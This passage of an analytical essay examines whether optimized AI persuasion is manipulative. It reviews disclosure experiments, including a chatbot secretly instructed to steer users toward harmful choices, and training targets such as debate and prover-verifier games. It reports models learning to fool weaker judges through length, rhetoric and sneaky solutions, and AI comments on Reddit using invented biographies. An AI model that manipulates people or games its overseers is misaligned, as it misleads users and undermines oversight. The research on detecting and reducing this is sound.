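A difference of degree can still affect how a message should be judged, because audiences interpret messages partly by what they assume about the sender. Someone who receives a long, detailed reply from a stranger may reasonably think that the writer spent time on it and knows the subject. At the debaters' pace, a reply as long as the AI's would take almost nine minutes to write. People who treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case are relying on a link between quantity and effort that holds for people but not for language models. Readers can also be wrong about how many drafts the sender discarded.

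A sender who knowingly relies on these assumptions takes advantage of a false belief. On a message-based account, this can count as a fault, because what readers believe about the sender is part of the circumstances in which they receive the message. A person who secretly hired a hundred writers to produce the same replies would be at fault too, but machines make producing them so easy that readers' assumptions are often false.

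Readers' reasonable expectations also depend on the setting. Members of r/changemyview had asked strangers to change their minds, so they could hardly object to attempts at persuasion. But the forum's rules excluded AI comments, so members had good reason to think that a person was arguing with them, and that a claim like "I work at a domestic violence shelter" came from someone who could have worked at one, even if the claim was a lie. Even the comments without an invented biography relied on readers believing that a person had written them.

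If people stopped assuming that the forum's comments came from humans, a machine-written comment would no longer exploit that assumption, but this would not restore the trust the forum had. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in remarks quoted by Retraction Watch whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Without that trust, people would discount even a member's truthful account of her work at a shelter, much as patients who can't tell how many drafts a clinic tried must discount the message from a clinic that tried only one.

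This argument applies to messages whose persuasiveness depends on who seems to be speaking or how much work seems to have gone into them. The plain flu text doesn't depend on either, because a patient who reads it assumes only that someone at the clinic knows the opening hours.

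## What audiences think when they learn how a message was made

Someone on r/changemyview who awarded a delta, which marks a changed view, to a shelter worker's comment would probably want it back if they learned that a language model had invented the shelter worker. The disclosure test generalizes this reaction by treating influence as suspect if it would stop working once people knew how it worked. Immanuel Kant gave an early version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. Breakey's sunlight test applies a similar idea to conversations. For nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask instead whether a government would be willing to defend its policy in public.

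These versions can give different answers. A clinic might be embarrassed to explain its flu text even if the text would still bring patients in after they heard the explanation. An experiment can measure the patients' response.

A message that loses its effect when people learn how it was made need not be manipulative. A patient who distrusts computers might ignore correct opening hours after learning that a language model wrote the reminder. Disclosure can also weaken a message for a good reason unrelated to manipulation, as when patients learn how many drafts of a vaccine argument the clinic discarded. A message that keeps its effect after disclosure may still be manipulative, since, as Kant saw, someone with enough power has no need to hide what he is doing.

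### Telling readers that AI wrote the message

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages. The researchers told a random third of participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

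Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points), and even the low end of that estimate, a loss of 1.7 points, is less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Ninety-two percent of participants believed the label they saw. Only older participants responded clearly worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.1 points.

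The study's design limits the conclusions it supports. "Expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is a flattering label, and messages labeled only "AI-generated" might persuade less. Gallegos and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, corrected its factual errors by hand, and picked policies on which few people hold firm views. Who makes that kind of argument matters little, but it matters a great deal for a personal story, so the invented biographies on Reddit would surely have lost most of their force under an accurate label.

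Other experiments have found that AI labels do harm a message. In one that Noels and colleagues describe, people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, readers said they liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less when the messages were attributed to an AI than to a body like the CDC. A third found that people considered an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it.

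Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues compared people's views before and after reading, whereas most of the studies that found a penalty asked people what they thought of the message or its source. A reader can dislike the source and still be persuaded. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that is consistent with this. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 people, AI communicators changed attitudes and behavior as much as human ones did, and were less effective only at changing people's stated intentions.

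### Warning people that an ad targets them

Readers can't learn from an authorship label how the sender chose the words for them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that came closer to giving people that information. The researchers took real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. Each participant rated five ads that didn't match their personality and ten that did. With five of the matching ads, participants also saw a popup warning that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. The table gives the average persuasiveness ratings on a five-point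 scale.

| Study | Participants | Not targeted | Targeted, no warning | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning lowered the ratings in every study, but the drop was statistically significant only in the last, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings are practically equivalent to no warning, which is a bit too strong. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still counted as having no effect. In the last study, the warning seems to have removed roughly two fifths of the advantage.

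These are also ratings of how persuasive the ads seemed, which is a weaker measure than a change in votes. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the popup, which said that the ad suited their personality, as a recommendation rather than a warning. Participants also knew that their personality data came from surveys they had filled in, which is much less alarming than a company inferring their personalities from browsing habits.

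### Exposing a hidden aim

Disclosure had a far larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, like risky investments, using tactics such as flattery and false scarcity. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that used a tactic, and could click a tag to see the exact phrase, how it might influence the reader and which hidden goal it served.

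Without these disclosures, participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was pushing, compared with 3.3 points with them. Participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less with the disclosures, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 without them.

The honest messages in the labeling study stayed persuasive after disclosure, and the manipulative chatbot did not. This doesn't show that disclosure defeats manipulation and leaves honest persuasion alone, because the disclosures differed at least as much as the messages. An "AI" label gives readers no particular reason to doubt an argument about college athletes. Telling someone that her AI financial adviser is meant to get her to take bad risks gives her an excellent reason to ignore its advice, even if it used no manipulative tactics. Smith and colleagues revealed the tactics and the hidden goal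 together, so their experiment can't show which mattered.

The interface also had information that ordinary readers lack, because it took the tactics from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to police manipulation by reading messages, even if a message-based account of manipulation is right.

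No participants in these experiments were told that a message had been chosen because it did best in a test. A clinic could easily study this by sending the Mill Road text to some patients and the same text to others with an added line, "We tried 20 versions of this reminder, and this one brought in the most people." The extra line seems unlikely to keep many patients home, since the clinic is open until 8 pm either way. The shaming text might do worse with the line, because patients would see that someone had chosen to shame them because it brought more people in.

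### Dislike of experiments

If patients did react badly to the extra line, this might have little to do with manipulation. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), 5,873 people across 16 studies read about someone who adopts policy A, adopts policy B, or runs a randomized experiment to compare them. Each person rated the appropriateness of only one of these decisions, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 and hanging it on a poster scored 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one of the two scored 2.74. Health professionals reacted much as laypeople did.

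When asked for their reasons, 18 percent of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1 percent of people who read about a single policy made that complaint, though nobody had asked the patients in that case either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting on people as such, and some of them used the phrase "guinea pigs".

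One of the real-world controversies behind this research was a message test by Pearson Education, which sells teaching software. Pearson randomly gave schools one of three versions of its software. Two showed students different encouraging messages, and the third showed none. The company was publicly criticized when the media reported the test. Meyer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have objected if Pearson had shown encouragement to everybody. That would have been the worse choice, because students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems.

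Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think the main result is largely a statistical mistake. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is a problem for 30 percent, but an experiment that assigns one or the other at random is a problem for 60 percent, even if none of them object to experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. When they estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They blame the descriptions for the results in the other two scenarios. For example, only the description of the experiment shows the hospital director withholding a cheap measure that could save lives.

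Meyer's group answered the statistical point by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment comparing them. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people did this for five scenarios. In four of them, the experiment still scored lower on average than each person's less-liked policy. Across all five, 24 percent called the experiment inappropriate but neither policy inappropriate. However, 37 percent ranked the experiment best of the three options, while 44 percent ranked it worst. Dietvorst and colleagues had already said that this design would solve the statistical problem but not the problem with the descriptions.

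Nina Mažar of Boston University and two colleagues at Aarhus University tested the finding again (Aarhus BSS, *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). Their conclusion is the title of Mažar's 2023 talk, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that participants had to read long descriptions of several hospitals and rate each on six dimensions, so they may just have stopped paying attention.

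Unease about A/B testing is poor evidence that the winning message is manipulative, whichever explanation of the unease is right. If many people dislike experiments as such, they would also dislike a trial of which flu text patients understand best, which manipulates nobody. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people object to what an experiment contains. They point out that the OkCupid experiment was objectionable because the dating site lied to users about how well they matched. By the same reasoning, people should object to a clinic's test of a shaming text because of the text itself. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* fits this view, since it treats most tests of health messages on social media as low-risk, though users rarely know about them, and reserves its stronger precautions for sensitive topics and for strategies that people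 might consider deceptive or manipulative.

A critic of optimized messages can fairly answer that these studies did not address her objection. The hospital director picks whichever method saves more patients, whereas the critic objects to picking whichever words are best at changing people's minds. She could hold that view and still be happy with randomized trials.

### What people call manipulative

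Surveys relevant to her objection mostly measure what people find acceptable. Carrella and colleagues cite several in which people disapprove of microtargeting, especially for political purposes. They also cite a survey in Germany, Britain and the US that found an "acceptability gap", meaning that people accept personalized content more readily than the collection of the data it requires. Other research found people less willing to accept targeting when a platform had inferred facts about them or tracked them across websites than when they had supplied the facts themselves. So the method affects people's judgments, even where the resulting ad might be the same. But people can find an ad unacceptable because it invades their privacy without thinking that it manipulates them.

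The DISARM experiment gives some evidence on whether motive matters to audiences. Participants who had seen no disclosures rated the chatbot's advice after the conversation, then rated the same advice again after learning the chatbot's hidden goal. Their ratings fell. This doesn't refute the identical-message objection, because participants were judging whether the advice was accurate, balanced and worth following. A hidden harmful goal is relevant to all of that, just as a doctor's payments from a drug company are relevant to her recommendation.

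A more direct study would show people the Mill Road text with different accounts of how it was made and ask whether the clinic manipulated its patients. Some would read that a nurse wrote it, and others that it brought in the most patients out of 20 versions. A third group would need to read that it was the version patients understood best. Without that group, nobody could tell whether people objected to choosing words for their persuasive effect or to experiments in general.

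A message can be manipulative even if it still works after people learn how it was made, because some manipulation is done openly, like the son's sulking over his mother's flu shot. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always stop it. Carrella and colleagues point to research on misinformation in which people kept relying on a false claim after accepting that it was false. A patient who learns that the clinic chose "Shame on you" for its effect may resent the clinic and still feel ashamed.

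Ordinary people's judgments about such cases are evidence because "manipulative" is an ordinary word, and philosophers test their definitions against similar reactions. Gorin's and Klenk's cases support their conclusions only to the extent that readers share the verdicts. But people also call influence manipulative when they merely resent it, and the experiments on experiments suggest that their verdicts can depend on how a case is described. If most people called the flu text manipulative when the clinic chose it for raising attendance, but fine when the clinic chose it for improving comprehension, that would support process-based accounts. A defender of message-based accounts could reply that these people were judging the clinic's character, but she would have to explain why they used a word that, on her view, applies to the text.

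## Training targets other than persuasive effect

A clinic can send patients the text message they understand best instead of the one that brings in the most patients. Developers can likewise train models with a reward other than persuasive effect. Each alternative is still a number, though, and a search for messages that score well on it may find some that its designers would never have approved.

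### Persuasion within limits

The smallest change keeps the persuasion metric and limits what a message may do to score well. Let $E(m)$ be the effect of message $m$, and let $V(m)$ rate its violations, such as false claims or undeserved guilt. The sender then looks for

$$\max_m E(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(m) \le c$$

where $c$ is the worst violation the sender will tolerate. Setting $c$ to zero gives a vetted pool. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so developers can turn the limit into a penalty:

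$$R(m) = E(m) - \lambda V(m)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is how many points of effect the sender will give up to avoid a violation of size 1. The table applies three weights to three flu texts. The numbers are invented, and effects are in percentage points of attendance.

| Text | Effect | Violation | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 5 | Reward, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that doses are running out | 8 | 1 | **8** | 3 | −2 |
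| Opening hours plus "Don't let your family down" | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | **4.5** | 3 |
| Opening hours alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The lie scores highest if $\lambda$ is below about 2.9, the guilt trip from there to about 6.7, and the plain text above that. The clinic can't tell from attendance figures which weight is right.

A big enough effect can also outweigh the penalty. If the false claim raised attendance by 20 points in a bad flu season, it would score 10 even with $\lambda$ at 10, and would win again. A firm limit would still exclude it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a firm limit in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, training a model to solve grade-school math problems. A solution got points for being convincing only if its answer was correct, and otherwise got a fixed low score. This worked less well in training than a reward that gave more weight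 to convincingness.

Having the right answers let them apply the limit exactly. For a flu text, people or another model have to rate the violations, and optimization then favors violations the raters miss. Omissions, such as not mentioning the sore arm, are especially easy to miss.

### Whether the audience ends up right

A developer could instead reward a message for bringing people closer to the truth. Suppose people state how likely they think a claim is, as a probability, before reading ($p_0$) and after ($p_1$). Let $o$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reward is the reduction in squared error:

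$$G = (p_0 - o)^2 - (p_1 - o)^2$$

A patient thinks there is a 40 percent chance that flu shots can't cause flu, and a text raises this to 70 percent. Because the claim is true, the squared error of the patient's belief falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and the text scores 0.27. If the claim were false, the same shift would score −0.33. A persuasion metric would record a gain of 30 points in both cases.

This reward also discourages overconfidence. Suppose 70 percent of a model's claims on some subject are true and listeners can't tell which. If the model leaves them 70 percent sure of each claim, their average squared error is 0.21. If it makes them certain, the error rises to 0.30, so the model gets a higher reward by conveying its doubts.

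To train a model to make people's beliefs more accurate, a developer needs questions with settled answers, people who don't already know them, and ideally a control group. Rewarding the model only for its own correct answers isn't enough. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

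Studies of audiences mostly show why this target differs from persuasion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They then talked with a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy did not really change, going from 51 to 49 percent. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the judgments of people who never saw the right answers were a poor guide to the truth.

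People can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues reproduce, a human adviser convinced the participant of the correct answer with mistaken reasoning. A reward for audience accuracy would give that adviser the maximum score, and would do the same for a model that flattered people into true beliefs. A developer can also game the target by choosing the questions, for example by never asking about side effects.

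### Giving the persuader an opponent

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person or a weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The reward still depends on persuading the judge, but each side also gains by exposing the other's errors.

An unopposed advocate for a wrong answer fails only if the judge spots the flaw unaided. An opponent can point out the flaw, so the judge only has to recognize it. Suppose a misleading argument convinces 60 percent of judges who hear it alone, and a sound one convinces 50 percent. If a good reply cuts these figures to 20 and 45 percent, best-of-n search picks the misleading argument when there is no opponent and the sound one when there is.

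Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters, not the judges, had the story. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. In the comparison setup, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

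| Judges | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n search, with arguments scored by a model without access to the correct answers. As debaters became more persuasive, judges answered more questions correctly, because the debaters improved more when they argued for the right answer. When a single model argued without an opponent, judges became less accurate as it became more persuasive. The judges in these comparisons were language models, so the results don't show that the same optimization would help people.

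The verified quotations also matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a story that made the wrong answer right. Patients reading an argument about vaccines rarely have a tool that checks every quotation.

Later results are mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. That is a real improvement, but the judges started below chance and ended not far above it. On a related subject that the debate hadn't covered, their accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, which could easily be luck. Debate helped GPT-5.2 as a judge, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which might also be luck.

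In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts on coding and logic problems where the judge could see everything. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

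Cooperation may suit weak judges better than debate does. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers who worked through their disagreement together beat debaters by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debaters with stronger judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) bears on whether lying is inherently harder than telling the truth. It reports that models argued best for positions that matched their own beliefs, which favors the truth only where those beliefs are true.

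In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate. The model played both solver and critic on math problems, and a weaker model judged whether the solver was right. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 percent rather than 72.6 percent, and stayed there much longer.

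But that result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also mention work by Wells and colleagues, in which training improved the solver's accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

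Rhetorical techniques can sway human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an opening claim that it kept returning to. The debaters were told not to invent facts. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical effects may be smaller. A fact-checker would have no reason to reject most of this rhetoric, so accuracy limits would not prevent it.

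### Arguments that a weaker checker can verify

In prover-verifier training, a small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, while a larger model, the prover, learns to convince it. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for convincing, correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and for convincing, wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. Each round trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so verifiers gradually became harder to fool.

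Contractors working under time limits also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, even though nobody had trained the prover on human reactions. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, though the researchers warn that this part of their human study had design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was far too small, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

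The method also reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the earlier prover solved about 60 percent of problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. They trained one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a weak verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the originals, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

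Both experiments relied on problems with known answers. A developer could train a model this way on arithmetic and hope it also explains vaccines more clearly, but neither experiment tested that.

### Endorsement after a delay or a reply

A developer who doesn't know which answers are correct can still test whether people stand by a change of mind, either by measuring their opinions again weeks later or by showing them the best reply to a message before measuring its effect. Suppose a frightening text raises willingness to get a flu shot by 10 points, but only 2 remain once patients have read a fair reply. A text that explains the risks raises it by 6 points, and 5 remain. Measuring after the reply would favor the text that explains the risks, even though the frightening one has a larger immediate effect.

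This target comes close to Tarsney's standard, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Carro and colleagues found that hearing both sides made people more accurate, but they recorded choices made right after the debate, not lasting opinions. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique produced most of the benefit, so a single good reply might be enough. However, their judges were all language models.

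Measuring an effect after a delay requires a larger trial. If the effect shrinks to 40 percent of its initial size within a month, roughly as GPT-4o's did, and opinions vary just as much from person to person, the trial needs about six times as many people to detect it. Some participants will also have dropped out by then, and they may be the ones who regretted changing their minds.

Senders can make endorsement last without giving better reasons:

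- They can keep sending reminders, so that the belief never has time to fade.
- They can write the "other side" themselves and make it weak.
- They can tell people in advance not to trust anyone who disagrees.
- They can push people into something they can't undo. A patient who has had the shot has a motive to believe that she chose well.

The long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily is open to some of the same tricks.

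### Removing the reward for changing the person

All the targets so far depend on someone's reaction to a message. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different approach called path-specific objectives. They start from a diagram of how an action leads to reward and mark as "delicate" the parts of the situation that the system should not use as a means of getting reward. Training then counts only the reward that doesn't pass through those parts.

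For a message $m$, let $s(m)$ be the reader's state of mind after reading it and $s_0$ the state she would have been in without it. Ordinary training uses $R(m, s(m))$. A path-specific objective uses

$$R(m, s_0)$$

which is the reward the message would have earned if it had left her state of mind alone.

Suppose a video service compares two feeds. A viewer would watch the calm feed for 10 minutes today and 10 tomorrow. She would watch the angry feed for 9 minutes today, but it would change her taste, and she would watch it for 15 minutes tomorrow. Ordinary training to maximize watch time would result in the angry feed, which totals 24 minutes to the calm feed's 20. A path-specific objective instead counts how long she would watch tomorrow if her taste had not changed. If that is 9 minutes, the angry feed scores 18, and the calm feed is chosen.

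This method suits recommendation systems better than flu reminders. A reminder works only by changing what a patient believes or has in mind, so if the clinic blocks that whole path, every text gets the same score. The clinic would instead have to allow changes in the patient's beliefs about the opening hours while blocking changes in her sense of shame, and to do that it would first have to decide which influences are legitimate.

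Removing the incentive to change a user's state of mind also doesn't stop flattery that leaves it unchanged. The simulated therapy users who gave a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement already wanted to hear it, so the encouragement would still be rewarded if their state of mind were held fixed. A model may also upset or mislead people by accident, since the objective doesn't reward it for leaving their state of mind alone.

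Nobody can observe $s_0$ once a person has read the message, so the developer has to estimate it. Training can exploit errors in that estimate as it exploits errors in a reward model. A rough substitute is to collect ratings from people whose beliefs the reply is unlikely to change, such as a pharmacist who already knows whether the vaccine advice is correct. Support for path-specific objectives is still much more theoretical than support for debate.

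### What a reason-revealing target would require

Klenk treats non-manipulation as a design problem. Designers first settle on a definition of manipulation, then ask the people affected how they understand it, and turn the result into technical requirements, repeating these steps as they learn more. He also wants designers to keep monitoring a system after release, because it may become manipulative only then.

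The definition of manipulation determines what designers build. If manipulation is hidden influence, a label disclosing the influence may be enough. On the indifference account, the system has to aim at revealing reasons, and Klenk admits that this still needs to be stated more exactly. He compares a message with what a sender who aimed to reveal reasons would have chosen. To make that comparison a training target, a developer would need someone to write or choose examples of messages that reveal reasons.

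Klenk doubts that software could recognize manipulation from wording alone. "You promised to give it to me!" might be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Using human raters is also difficult, because their judgments of manipulation vary and may differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. He also imagines an AI system that persuades its users that tricks and pressure are legitimate. If the system were rewarded according to those users' ratings, it would get a higher reward by changing their standards. A rating question such as "Did this message help you see your reasons?" would then measure how well the system had persuaded users to approve of its message.

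Behavior is a more robust measure, because a reason should matter more to the people it applies to. Suppose the text about late opening raises attendance by 6 points among patients who work until six and by 1 point among those who are free all day, while a shaming text raises it by 4 points in both groups. If the clinic rewarded the difference between the groups, the first text would score 5 and the shaming text 0. But this measure could also reward a text like "Too busy at work to protect your family?", which might work much better on people who work late without giving them any new reason to come.

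Any reward based on what an audience says or does after reading a message can favor messages that sway people by the wrong means. Useful proxies make it harder for such messages to score well by requiring them to match an answer key, survive an opponent's reply or still convince people a month later. Debate is the clearest example because its reward is explicitly a persuasion metric, and any protection comes from the opponent, the judge and the rules.

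### How the targets fare on each account

The table applies Klenk's indifference account, which is process-based, and the message-based accounts of Tarsney and of El-Sayed and colleagues.

| Target | Indifference account | Message-based accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted pool in which every text gives a reason | Satisfied on the looser standard | Satisfied if vetting also covers omissions |
| Audience accuracy | Not satisfied if a trick that taught the right answer could win | Usually satisfies Tarsney; satisfies El-Sayed only if the message exploited no bias |
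| Debate or prover-verifier training | Doubtful, since the model uses whatever convinces | Satisfied only as far as the judge resists rhetoric |
| Endorsement after a delay or a reply | Not satisfied by itself | Satisfies Tarsney if people had the relevant information |
| Blocked path through the person | Not satisfied by itself | Not satisfied by itself |

Only the vetted pool clearly satisfies both kinds of account, and only if the vetting is demanding. A penalty satisfies them less well, because the sender would still use a lie that persuaded people well enough. An accuracy target can satisfy both if the questions test whether people understand why an answer is right, and if checkers reject messages that exploit a bias. The blocked path does best on the mixed account of Pepp and colleagues, where manipulation depends on whether a message is there partly because it tends to bypass people's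 reasoning. If training gives no reward for bypassing it, that can't be why the message is there.

Debate is harder to classify because the debater and the developer have different aims. The debater would use a fallacy if that would help it win, but the developer may have chosen debate because she expects sound arguments to win. If her aim explains the messages, debate can satisfy a process-based account, just as rules of evidence can make a trial a reasonable way to find the truth even though neither lawyer is trying to find it. But the trained assistant may later talk to patients with no opponent present, and then the developer's aim no longer ensures that anyone will answer a bad argument.
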